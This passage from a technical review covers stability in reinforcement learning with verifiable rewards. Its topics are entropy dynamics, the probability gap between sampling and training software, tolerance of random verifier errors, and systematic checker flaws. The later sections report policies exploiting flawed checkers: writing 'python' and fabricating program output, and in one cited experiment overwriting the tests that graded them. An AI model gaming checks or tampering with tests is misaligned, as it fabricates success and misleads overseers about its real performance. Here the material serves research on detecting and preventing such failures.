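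Correct rewards contribute to the decline in entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) found that training on true rewards has an entropy-lowering effect that training on random rewards lacks, and attributed it to the suppression of wrong reasoning paths. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the decline to the reinforcement of successful responses. The policy samples likely tokens most often, so a positive advantage usually makes a likely token even likelier and its alternatives less likely. A negative advantage usually does the reverse. Their experiment supports this explanation, with entropy ending at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with non-positive ones.

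GRPO's clipping adds to the imbalance. With an upper bound of 1.2 on the probability ratio, the training objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to above 1.2% in one round, but it can push a token at 90% to 100%. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper bound, a change known as Clip-Higher.

Jin and colleagues tested what low entropy costs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times on the same problems with four updates per batch, and changed only how they controlled entropy. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

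| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, upper bound 1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, upper bound 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| GRPO, with an entropy bonus below the initial level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

The run that lost nearly all its entropy did about as well as the others on a single attempt, but it lost about 2.5 points on pass@64, which depends on variety among attempts. Entropy collapse is mainly a loss of exploration, and accuracy need not collapse with it. The danger is that a policy whose attempts are all alike finds no new solutions and produces more groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, leaving nothing to compare.

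A sudden rise in entropy looks more dangerous. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied runs in which the reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed down. Entropy rose sharply at the same time in every run. They estimated how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy, then repeated the training. Removing the updates that would raise entropy most kept all four combinations of model and dataset stable. When they also removed the updates that would lower it most, all four collapsed earlier than with no filtering. Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, for example, collapsed after about 250 steps instead of 500.

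The second filter removed more updates than the first but made matters worse, so the first filter's benefit cannot come simply from training less. YSS and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which training collapses, so their results do not show how common collapse is. The results also do not establish what triggers the rise in entropy.

### Two sets of probabilities

One possible trigger is the widening gap that Dong and colleagues saw between the probabilities computed by the sampling software and those computed by the training software. The gap arises because the two programs add numbers in different orders, and computer arithmetic rounds at each step. These differences matter most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny difference can change which subnetworks process a token, which changes everything computed afterwards.

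A few tokens can cause most of the instability if the sampling software and the training software give them very different probabilities. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling software but only about 0.01 in the training software. For the other tokens in the same response, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001. Gradients and entropy also surged in batches with more of these anomalous tokens. Long chains of thought are more likely to contain one. If one token in 100,000 were anomalous, 0.5% of 500-token responses would contain at least one, compared with 18% of 20,000-token responses.

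*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect by comparing vLLM, a standard program for generating rollouts, with VeXact, which the researchers built to generate them with exactly the same probabilities as the training software. The rewards, data and training algorithm were the same for both. The algorithm was REINFORCE, with one update per batch and no clipping, and the model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters.

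With vLLM, training began to deteriorate after step 280. The average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward kept rising to 0.753 and the score to 0.534. For a smaller model trained with GRPO, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact but fell to about 0.4 with vLLM. When the training software recomputed the probabilities, as is usual, the reward with vLLM eventually fell to almost zero.

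A direct check of the updates suggests that training can collapse because some token probabilities move in the wrong direction even when the rewards are correct. With vLLM, 17.3% of the tokens examined in the first ten steps became less likely after a positive advantage or more likely after a negative one. With VeXact, none did.

The standard correction multiplies each token's update by $k = p/q$, where $p$ is its probability in the training software and $q$ its probability in the sampling software. This is exact on average, but it would multiply the update for a token with $q = 0.01$ and $p = 0.4$ by 40. Developers therefore cap $k$, which introduces a small bias.

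Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. If $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the two programs in log-odds, then

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

A gap of 2 gives a weight of 1.06 when $p = 0.99$ but 6.75 when $p = 0.1$, so a fixed cap on the weight mostly affects tokens the policy is unsure about. Capping $\varepsilon$ instead gave the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models. In the VeXact study, capping the weights and discarding whole responses with large gaps gave results close to those with no gap. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), adjusting the learning rate during training can also control the gap.

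### Which kind of stability a correct reward secures

A correct reward makes the measured reward match true accuracy on the training problems, but the measured reward tracks accuracy on new problems only loosely. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch from one to four, the training reward rose, but average benchmark accuracy rose by less than a point and pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%.

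Correct rewards do not limit the length of the chain of thought. Yeo and colleagues had to add a length term, and then a repetition penalty to limit the policy's exploitation of that term. Correct rewards also do not keep the updates sound. The vLLM and VeXact runs used the same answer checks, but only the vLLM runs collapsed. Correct rewards do make such failures easier to notice. When a policy hacks its verifier, the reward keeps rising, but in the vLLM runs it fell along with the policy's performance, so developers could see the problem on the training curve and go back to an earlier copy of the model.

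## How much random error in the rewards can training tolerate?

Training can tolerate a lot of random error. In theory, it keeps moving in the right direction as long as the verifier rewards correct responses more often than wrong ones. In some experiments, flipping 20% or even 40% of the rewards lowered accuracy by only a few points. In others, accuracy fell by as much as 30 points, partly because of how the researchers set up the training.

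Here, an error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. For example, a verifier makes random errors if it rejects one correct answer in ten, whatever the notation or wording. If it rejects every answer written as a fraction, its errors are not random, because they depend on notation, and the policy can learn to avoid fractions. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous than random ones, even when they are rare at first.

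### From error rates to learning speed

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors change the updates in GRPO. Let $f_+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that earn the reward, and $f_-$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that do not. Their result depends mainly on one number:

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

This is Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It equals the share of correct responses that earn the reward minus the share of wrong responses that do. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. A verifier that ignores the response has $J = 0$, whether it accepts half of all responses or 90% of them. If $J$ is negative, wrong responses earn the reward more often than correct ones.

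Suppose that a share $p$ of the policy's responses to a problem is correct. The mean reward $q$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ are then

$$q = p(1-f_-) + (1-p)f_+ = f_+ + Jp, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

In a large group, GRPO gives each rewarded response an advantage of $(1-q)/\sigma$ and each unrewarded one $-q/\sigma$. Correct responses earn the reward with probability $1-f_-$ and wrong ones with probability $f_+$, so their average advantages are

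$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{1-f_--q}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{f_+-q}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $q$ from the numerator and leaves a gap of $J/\sigma$.

Take a problem on which 70% of responses are wrong, and a verifier with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. Then $J = 0.7$, and the errors have this effect:

| | No errors | With errors |
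|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation | 0.458 | 0.462 |
| Average advantage, correct responses | +1.53 | +1.06 |
| Average advantage, wrong responses | −0.65 | −0.45 |
| Gap | 2.18 | 1.51 |

The mean reward hardly changes, so a developer watching it would not notice the errors. The gap shrinks by 31%, but correct responses still receive higher rewards on average.

To turn the gap into a speed, consider the log-odds of a correct response. A correct response with advantage $A$ shifts them in proportion to $(1-p)A$, and a wrong one in proportion to $-pA$. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives an average shift of $p(1-p)J/\sigma$. Converting from log-odds back to a probability adds another factor of $p(1-p)$:

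$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. Accuracy therefore rises if $J$ is positive, stays put on average if $J$ is zero, and falls if $J$ is negative. In the example, learning is 31% slower at that point and goes in the same direction as without errors.

If $J$ is positive and the policy solves the problem at least occasionally, the equation predicts that accuracy will rise to 100%, however noisy the verifier. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", because the noise changes only how fast accuracy rises. They extend the result to policies with many different ways of being right or wrong, and to clipped updates as long as the steps are small. In these cases too, whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on the sign of $J$.

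### Which errors cost most

As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues say that a verifier with $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps. The true cost also depends on $\sigma$, and so on how hard the problem is for the policy. The next table uses their formula to compare two verifiers that both have $J = 0.8$. It gives the speed of learning as a percentage of the speed without errors:

| Correct responses | 20% false positives only | 20% false negatives only |
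|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 89% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 95% | 89% | 41% |

False positives do the most harm on problems that the policy rarely solves. If only 5% of responses are correct and the verifier also rewards 20% of the wrong ones, about four in five rewarded responses are wrong. False negatives do the most harm on problems that the policy nearly always solves, because most unrewarded responses are then correct.

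### What happens on each side of zero

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They took the result of running the tests as the truth, then flipped it at random at chosen rates. Each run made two passes through 10,239 problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and they repeated each setting five times. The model started at about 12.8% on 594 held-out problems and ended as follows:

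| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training switches from improving the policy to harming it at the point the theory predicts. Training with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the policy, while training with one that was slightly worse than chance ruined it.

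The formula predicts the speed of change less well. At $J = -0.1$ it predicts a push less than a third as strong as in the run that gained 1.8 points, yet accuracy fell almost to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating policy may write longer responses, which hit the token limit and receive no reward even when the reasoning is sound. That would add false negatives and lower $J$ further.

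False positives do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$, with scores of 14.6% and 16.0% respectively. Rad and colleagues connect this result to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply that false negatives should do more harm at that stage. The share of wrong responses eventually falls as $1/t^2$ when there are no false negatives, but only as $1/t$ when there are some.

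The low starting accuracy explains the result better. If 12.8% of responses are correct, the formula predicts that training runs at 52% of its error-free speed with only false negatives and 23% with only false positives. For groups of eight, the gap narrows to about 33% against 27%, because with only false negatives, 73% of groups contain no rewarded response and cause no update. These figures assume that all problems are equally hard, which is not true of real problems. If this explanation is right, false negatives would do more harm than false positives for a policy that already solves most of its training problems.

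Most verifiers in use have a $J$ well above zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based verifier that had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives on MATH-500, which gives $J = 0.90$. A language model acting as verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its $J$ was 0.50. If these errors were random, both verifiers would be good enough to learn from.

### Flipping whole groups or single responses

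Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the most striking evidence of tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO with no KL penalty. For a randomly chosen share of questions, they flipped the reward of every response, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers 0. Without flips, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With 40% of questions flipped, it still reached 72.0%. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, the model failed to learn.

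This is a weaker test of tolerance than it looks, because the model could reach a similar score without any answer check. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using phrases from a list of 40, such as "we know that", and penalised repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it reached the length limit. They conclude that the model had learned to reason in pretraining and that reinforcement learning mostly brought this out. If so, many kinds of reward would take it past 70%, and the benchmark can show only about five points of further gain from correct rewards.

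Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a more careful series. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and scored it by the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. They redrew the flips each time a problem came up. Without flips, the score rose from 0.487 to 0.890 late in training. When they flipped whole groups, this late score was less than one point lower at every rate up to 20%, 2.0 points lower at 30% and 8.4 points lower at 40%. The losses of less than one point are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

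Flipping the same share of rewards in smaller units did more damage. These are the best scores with a flip rate of 10%, for Qwen3-8B and for a second model, GLM-Z1-9B:

| What they flipped together | Qwen3-8B | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all responses in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
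| One test for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The runs with single flips lost 3.0 to 4.6 points. Plesner and colleagues ran these settings only once or twice, but the results were consistent across the two models.

The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain the difference. Flipping a whole group turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is

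$$(1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A$$

With 20% flips, the average update is 60% of its normal size and points in the same direction. The order of the responses within each group is either unchanged or completely reversed, so good and bad responses are still separated.

Flipping single rewards can also create differences within a group that had none. Suppose that all 16 responses to a problem are wrong. If all their rewards flip to 1, the rewards are still equal and cause no update. If only one flips, that response is treated as the only correct one and gets an advantage of +3.87. At a flip rate of 10%, 81% of groups whose responses are all wrong or all correct contain at least one flip. As more groups become all correct during training, a noisy verifier keeps causing large random updates where an accurate one would cause none. These updates cancel on average, but in a run of limited length they still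 shift the policy.

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought that flipping them for single responses would only make the reward sparser and slow convergence. They did not report a run to check this, and the results of Plesner and colleagues suggest that single flips harm training more, at least with GRPO.

Real errors probably lie between the two. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate of 0.53 for the correlation between a rule-based verifier's errors within groups of eight responses. A correlation of 1 would mean that the verifier misjudges either all the responses in a group or none of them. Part of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others.

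Plesner and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of false positives and false negatives, but their design could not show which kind of error harms training more. For each group, they decided independently whether to reject all correct results and whether to accept all wrong ones. If exactly one of these happens, every reward in the group becomes the same and the update vanishes. If both happen, every advantage reverses. Swapping the two error rates does not change how likely each of these outcomes is.

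### Budgets, penalties and clipping

The largest losses come from El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025). According to Gupta and Joshi, independent random flips lowered their models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That seems to contradict the claim that random errors slow learning without changing its outcome ("rate, not fate"), but three features of the set-up could turn slower learning into a lower final score.

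A run with noisy rewards can catch up with a clean run only if training continues after the clean run levels off. Accuracy in the runs of Lv and colleagues had levelled off within 150 steps, and Plesner and colleagues' clean runs were near their peak when they compared scores. Rad and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, and accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so a delay in learning appeared as lower final accuracy. Their runs therefore confirm the predicted direction of the effect but cannot confirm that noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy.

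El Mansouri and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which changes the theory's prediction about the endpoint. Accuracy settles at the point $p^*$ where the penalty's pull toward the reference copy balances the reward's pull toward correct answers:

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right) = c\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^*(1-p^*)$$

Here $p_0$ is the accuracy of the reference copy, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward at $p^*$, and $c$ collects the learning rate and other constants. A smaller $J$ weakens the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty. If the reference copy has 30% accuracy and the penalty would stop accuracy at 80% with error-free rewards, then with the earlier example of 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, accuracy would stop at about 70%, however long training continued. When $J$ is negative,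 the penalty helps by keeping accuracy from falling to zero.

Finally, El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that in a short run with clipping restored, the score of the model trained on noisy rewards without correction rose by about 6 points. Clipping caps how much each token's probability can change, so it also limits the damage from a response rewarded by mistake. Rad and colleagues' theory does not account for this benefit because it assumes steps too small for clipping to matter.

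The optimiser can also offset some of the slowdown. Most developers use Adam, which divides each update by a running measure of the size of recent gradients. If errors shrank every gradient by the same factor, Adam would largely restore the original step size. But errors also add random variation, which Adam cannot remove, so the formula for the speed of learning predicts the direction of training better than it predicts the number of steps.

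### Why models differ

The same flips can affect models very differently. Gupta and Joshi report that in the study by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped. With $J = 0.4$, the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference from Qwen to Llama's weaker reasoning skills, since Llama also did worse with clean rewards.

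Even in theory, random errors slow a weaker model's learning more. If 30% of individual rewards are flipped at random, the formula gives 40% of the normal speed on problems the model solves half the time, but only 19% on problems it solves 5% of the time. Slower learning leaves more time for failures that occur even with correct rewards, such as responses growing past the length limit.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that the match between model and task matters more than the model alone. With random rewards, which have $J = 0$, Qwen2.5-7B still did reasonably well on mathematics, while Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing meaningful. Both models improved on some simpler reasoning tasks, but neither improved on difficult logic puzzles. A model that already has the skills for a task may need little information from the reward, so its tolerance of errors is weak evidence of how the same errors would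 affect a task it has yet to learn.

The programming runs of Plesner and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3.1-8B is not simply fragile. With flipped groups, its best scores ranged from 0.643 to 0.678, compared with 0.658 for clean training. The clean runs fell from that peak to 0.505 by the end, so this model can deteriorate without any added errors. A collapse in one run at one flip rate is therefore weak evidence about the rate at which errors become harmful.

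### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often the verifier errs, they can try to correct the updates for its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two ways to do this.

The backward correction reconstructs what the reward would have been on average without errors. The standard formula replaces the observed reward $r$ with

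$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - f_+}{J}$$

In the example with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a rewarded response gets 1.29 and an unrewarded one gets −0.14. Correct responses then average $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ and wrong ones average 0, as with a perfect verifier, but individual rewards vary more. With 45% errors of each kind, $J$ is 0.1 and the two values become 5.5 and −4.5, so a few lucky responses can dominate an update.

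The forward correction avoids dividing by $J$ and needs only the false-negative rate. It can weight rewarded responses by $f_-$ and the rest by $-(1-f_-)$. Correct responses then have an average weight of zero, and wrong ones $-J$. In the example, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8, and the averages are 0 and −0.7. Only the difference between the averages affects the expected update, so it has the same direction as with correct rewards but is 70% as large.

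Neither correction has any effect if developers apply it before GRPO normalises the rewards, because the normalisation cancels any shift or positive rescaling, including division by $J$. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after normalisation, as do El Mansouri and colleagues.

This also limits what a correction can add. When errors are purely random and $J$ is positive, the average update already points in the right direction, so a correction would mainly restore its size. A higher learning rate or longer training might do much the same. Corrections should help more when a KL penalty competes with the reward, or when error rates differ between kinds of problem, so that some lose more influence than others.

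The results Gupta and Joshi report fit this expectation. In a test where false negatives depended on the format of the answer, Cai and colleagues' forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics by correcting reward models' errors. Leaving errors uncorrected can also harm abilities outside the training task. In one of Cai and colleagues' noisy runs, for example, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

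*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) takes a related approach, reweighting the advantages according to an error rate that the developer assumes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.0% on mathematics benchmarks with this method and 51.5% with ordinary GRPO. The whole gain is hard to attribute to correcting for verifier errors, because the method also gives up some learning speed for stability.

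Someone still has to measure the error rates. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small model-based verifier recheck about 10% of the answers that the rules reject. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate both the false-positive and false-negative rates before training, using a set of problems with trusted labels. Estimates made before training can become outdated as the policy's responses change.

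Both corrections also assume that every correct response has the same chance of rejection, and every wrong one the same chance of acceptance. Wrong reference answers break this assumption, because the verifier then rewards one particular wrong answer every time it appears. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on such labels even when it was given the true error rates. They also report that nobody has tested either correction against errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

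## Which errors in a checker make training stall or collapse?

Training can stall or collapse when a checker rewards wrong responses that share a feature the policy can learn to produce. The feature may be as small as a single word. Rejecting correct responses that share a feature usually only delays training, because the policy can learn to answer correctly without that feature.

Both kinds of error are systematic. They depend on the content of the response or on the problem, so they do not average out over many updates as random flips do. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled experiments on these errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They built a perfect checker, added one known flaw at a time, and observed how each one affected training.

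### One flaw at a time

The problems were sums of decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems with their answers. In each run, the flawed checker assigned the rewards, while the perfect one scored the same responses without affecting the updates. The researchers could therefore compare the true reward with the measured one and see how the checker's error rate changed as the policy learned.

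They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. These are their scores after training, on 500 new problems:

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
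| Rejects correct answers if the response sets formulas on their own line | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting correct answers because of their layout did almost no lasting harm. The models first learned to avoid the layout, then improved much as they would have with a perfect checker. In a more extreme test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every response in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words, and both then got better at arithmetic.

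A delay can still lower the final score if training stops too soon. OLMo was well behind after 500 steps with random rejections, and it reached only 84.6% when the checker required the formula layout instead of forbidding it. The policy also cannot avoid some rejections. If a checker rejects every correct answer in a subject, the policy gets no reward there whatever it does, and learns nothing about that subject.

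Training plateaued when the checker accepted near misses. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, because the policy had learned to give answers close to the correct one. All four attempts at a problem then usually earned the same reward, so the updates shrank. The measured reward was nearly perfect, but the policy still got many of the sums wrong.

Even the accuracy gained before a plateau may reflect little improvement in skill. The untrained Qwen model solved 53.3% of the problems when the researchers made its sampling less random, so much of the rise from 20.6% to between 64% and 69% may reflect more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

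### Why one word stalls training and another ruins it

The checker gave the same reward for "Certainly" and "python", but the updates also reinforced the rest of the response. The policy that learned to write "Certainly" opened its responses with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. The policy that learned to write "python" produced a short program and made up the program's output. One such response gave −33.0534 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

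Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\,[A^* \mid \text{the response contains } t]$$

Here $A^*$ is the advantage that a response would have under the perfect checker, and the average covers only the responses that contain the trigger. For a single problem and a large group, the average equals $(a-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's overall accuracy and $a$ is its accuracy when the trigger is present. If a policy is right 20% of the time overall but 30% of the time when it uses a trigger phrase, the phrase has a conditional advantage of +0.25. If its accuracy with the phrase is 10% instead, the value is −0.25.

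To test the idea, they chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's responses. They trained one model per phrase, for up to 300 steps, with a checker that accepted any response containing it. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
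| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase in its additions |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase while solving the problem |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the problem without the phrase |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads even if it starts out rare, because correct responses tend to contain it and the policy learns the two together. Training then plateaus. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage makes training collapse if it is common at the start, but tends to disappear if it is rare.

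Competition between rewarded behaviours probably explains why the rare ones die out. The policy learns only from responses it samples, so a common behaviour that earns reward grows faster than a rare one. A phrase that occurs in 12.8% of responses appears in 42% of groups of four, compared with 22% for a phrase that occurs in 5.9%. If the policy masters the arithmetic first, every response earns the reward with or without the phrase, so the phrase no longer brings any advantage.

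A trigger that works only some of the time is also much less dangerous. When the checker accepted "python" responses 80% of the time, training was very slow but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the flaw, and training was close to normal. The likely reason is that a made-up answer then gets an average reward of 0.5, which is less than the policy gets from solving the problems once it can solve more than half of them.

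Whether a checker's errors harm training therefore depends on the policy as well as the checker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during its run, so it was unharmed by a checker that ruined training for two other models. Accepting near misses did this model more harm. Its accuracy fell at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%, perhaps because it could already get close to the right answer and more precision earned no extra reward.

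Earlier training can make it easier for a model to learn to cheat. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models could overwrite the tests that graded them. Six models were first trained on example responses, only 1.2% of which tampered with the tests. Two of the six began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Two of the eight models trained without such examples also learned to tamper, but their true reward only levelled off.

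### Why the starting error rate predicts so little

Before training, the checker that accepted "to the result" and the one that accepted "reason step by" each passed roughly one wrong response in eight and rejected no correct ones, which gives a Youden's index of nearly 0.9. Yet the policy trained with one levelled off at 0.68, while the policy trained with the other fell to 0.02. Random errors at the same rate would have slowed learning only slightly. Even a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered performance by only three to six points.

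A checker with a lower error rate can lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues halved the near-miss range, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the correct answer or only below it. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but true accuracy ended lower, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate, whereas a two-sided range keeps the correct answer in the middle.

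Flaws can also interact. When a checker both rejected English and accepted "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped using the English word and was only delayed in its training, while OLMo collapsed completely.

The form of an error therefore matters more than its rate. A developer needs to know which wrong responses earn the reward, how often the policy already produces them, and what would happen to accuracy if it produced only those responses. They can't learn any of this from a single error rate measured on a fixed set of responses.

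### Correct answers that the rules reject

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly make the safer kind of systematic error, which is rejecting correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Four common checkers then compared each rewrite with the original. Each checker accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites in forms it is meant to handle. Two of the four were configurations of the same library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

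Most of these mistakes are trivial. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, which developers can fix with a few lines of code. A policy can also learn to leave out the full stop. Xin did no training, and real policies do not write answers in these forms at equal rates, so the figures are weak evidence of how many rewards a training run would lose.

The audit also found a near-miss false positive. One checker treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Its average error rate on off-by-one answers was 16%, which does not show the threshold. A policy would have to nearly solve a problem to benefit from this error, so by analogy with the arithmetic experiments, training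 would probably plateau rather than collapse.

The best evidence on real responses that checkers wrongly rejected comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated solutions to problems from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems, and examined about 226,000 that a popular rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer, as when the response was "odd" and the reference answer was "Any odd number of participants".

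A policy cannot easily learn to avoid a mismatch like that, because it is not shown the wording of the reference answer. Early in one training run, the rules found no correct attempt on 50% of the problems, while the language models found none on 35%. On the 15% of problems that make up the difference, the policy had produced a correct answer, but the rules marked every attempt wrong, so GRPO made no update.

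TinyV, Xu and colleagues' proposed remedy, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". It rechecks only answers the rule-based checker rejected, which adds about 6% to training time. It raised the average score over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

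Most of that gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to verify. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. These three may understate the benefit, because they were graded by the same rules used to train the comparison models. But the researchers chose training problems on which correct answers were likely to be rejected, so gains on ordinary data could be smaller.

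TinyV also replaces a safe error with a potentially dangerous one, because it can accept wrong answers that the rules would have rejected. Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported. A different fine-tuned verifier of the same size accepted gibberish once a policy was trained against it, although that verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and TinyV does not.

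### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Tests for code tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting incorrect code. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, in which an automated attacker got a known-incorrect fix past the tests on 28.5% of the tasks it tried.

Weak tests did surprisingly little harm in the one experiment that isolated their effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a standard collection. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used about a hundred extra tests per task from a later project. The two sets of runs were otherwise the same, and each run lasted 400 steps.

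The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points. On held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, the policies trained on strong tests were 0.2 points better (90% interval −0.4 to 0.7), though differences smaller than about 1.5 points were hard to detect with five runs. The extra reward was therefore mostly measurement error, with little visible effect on ability.

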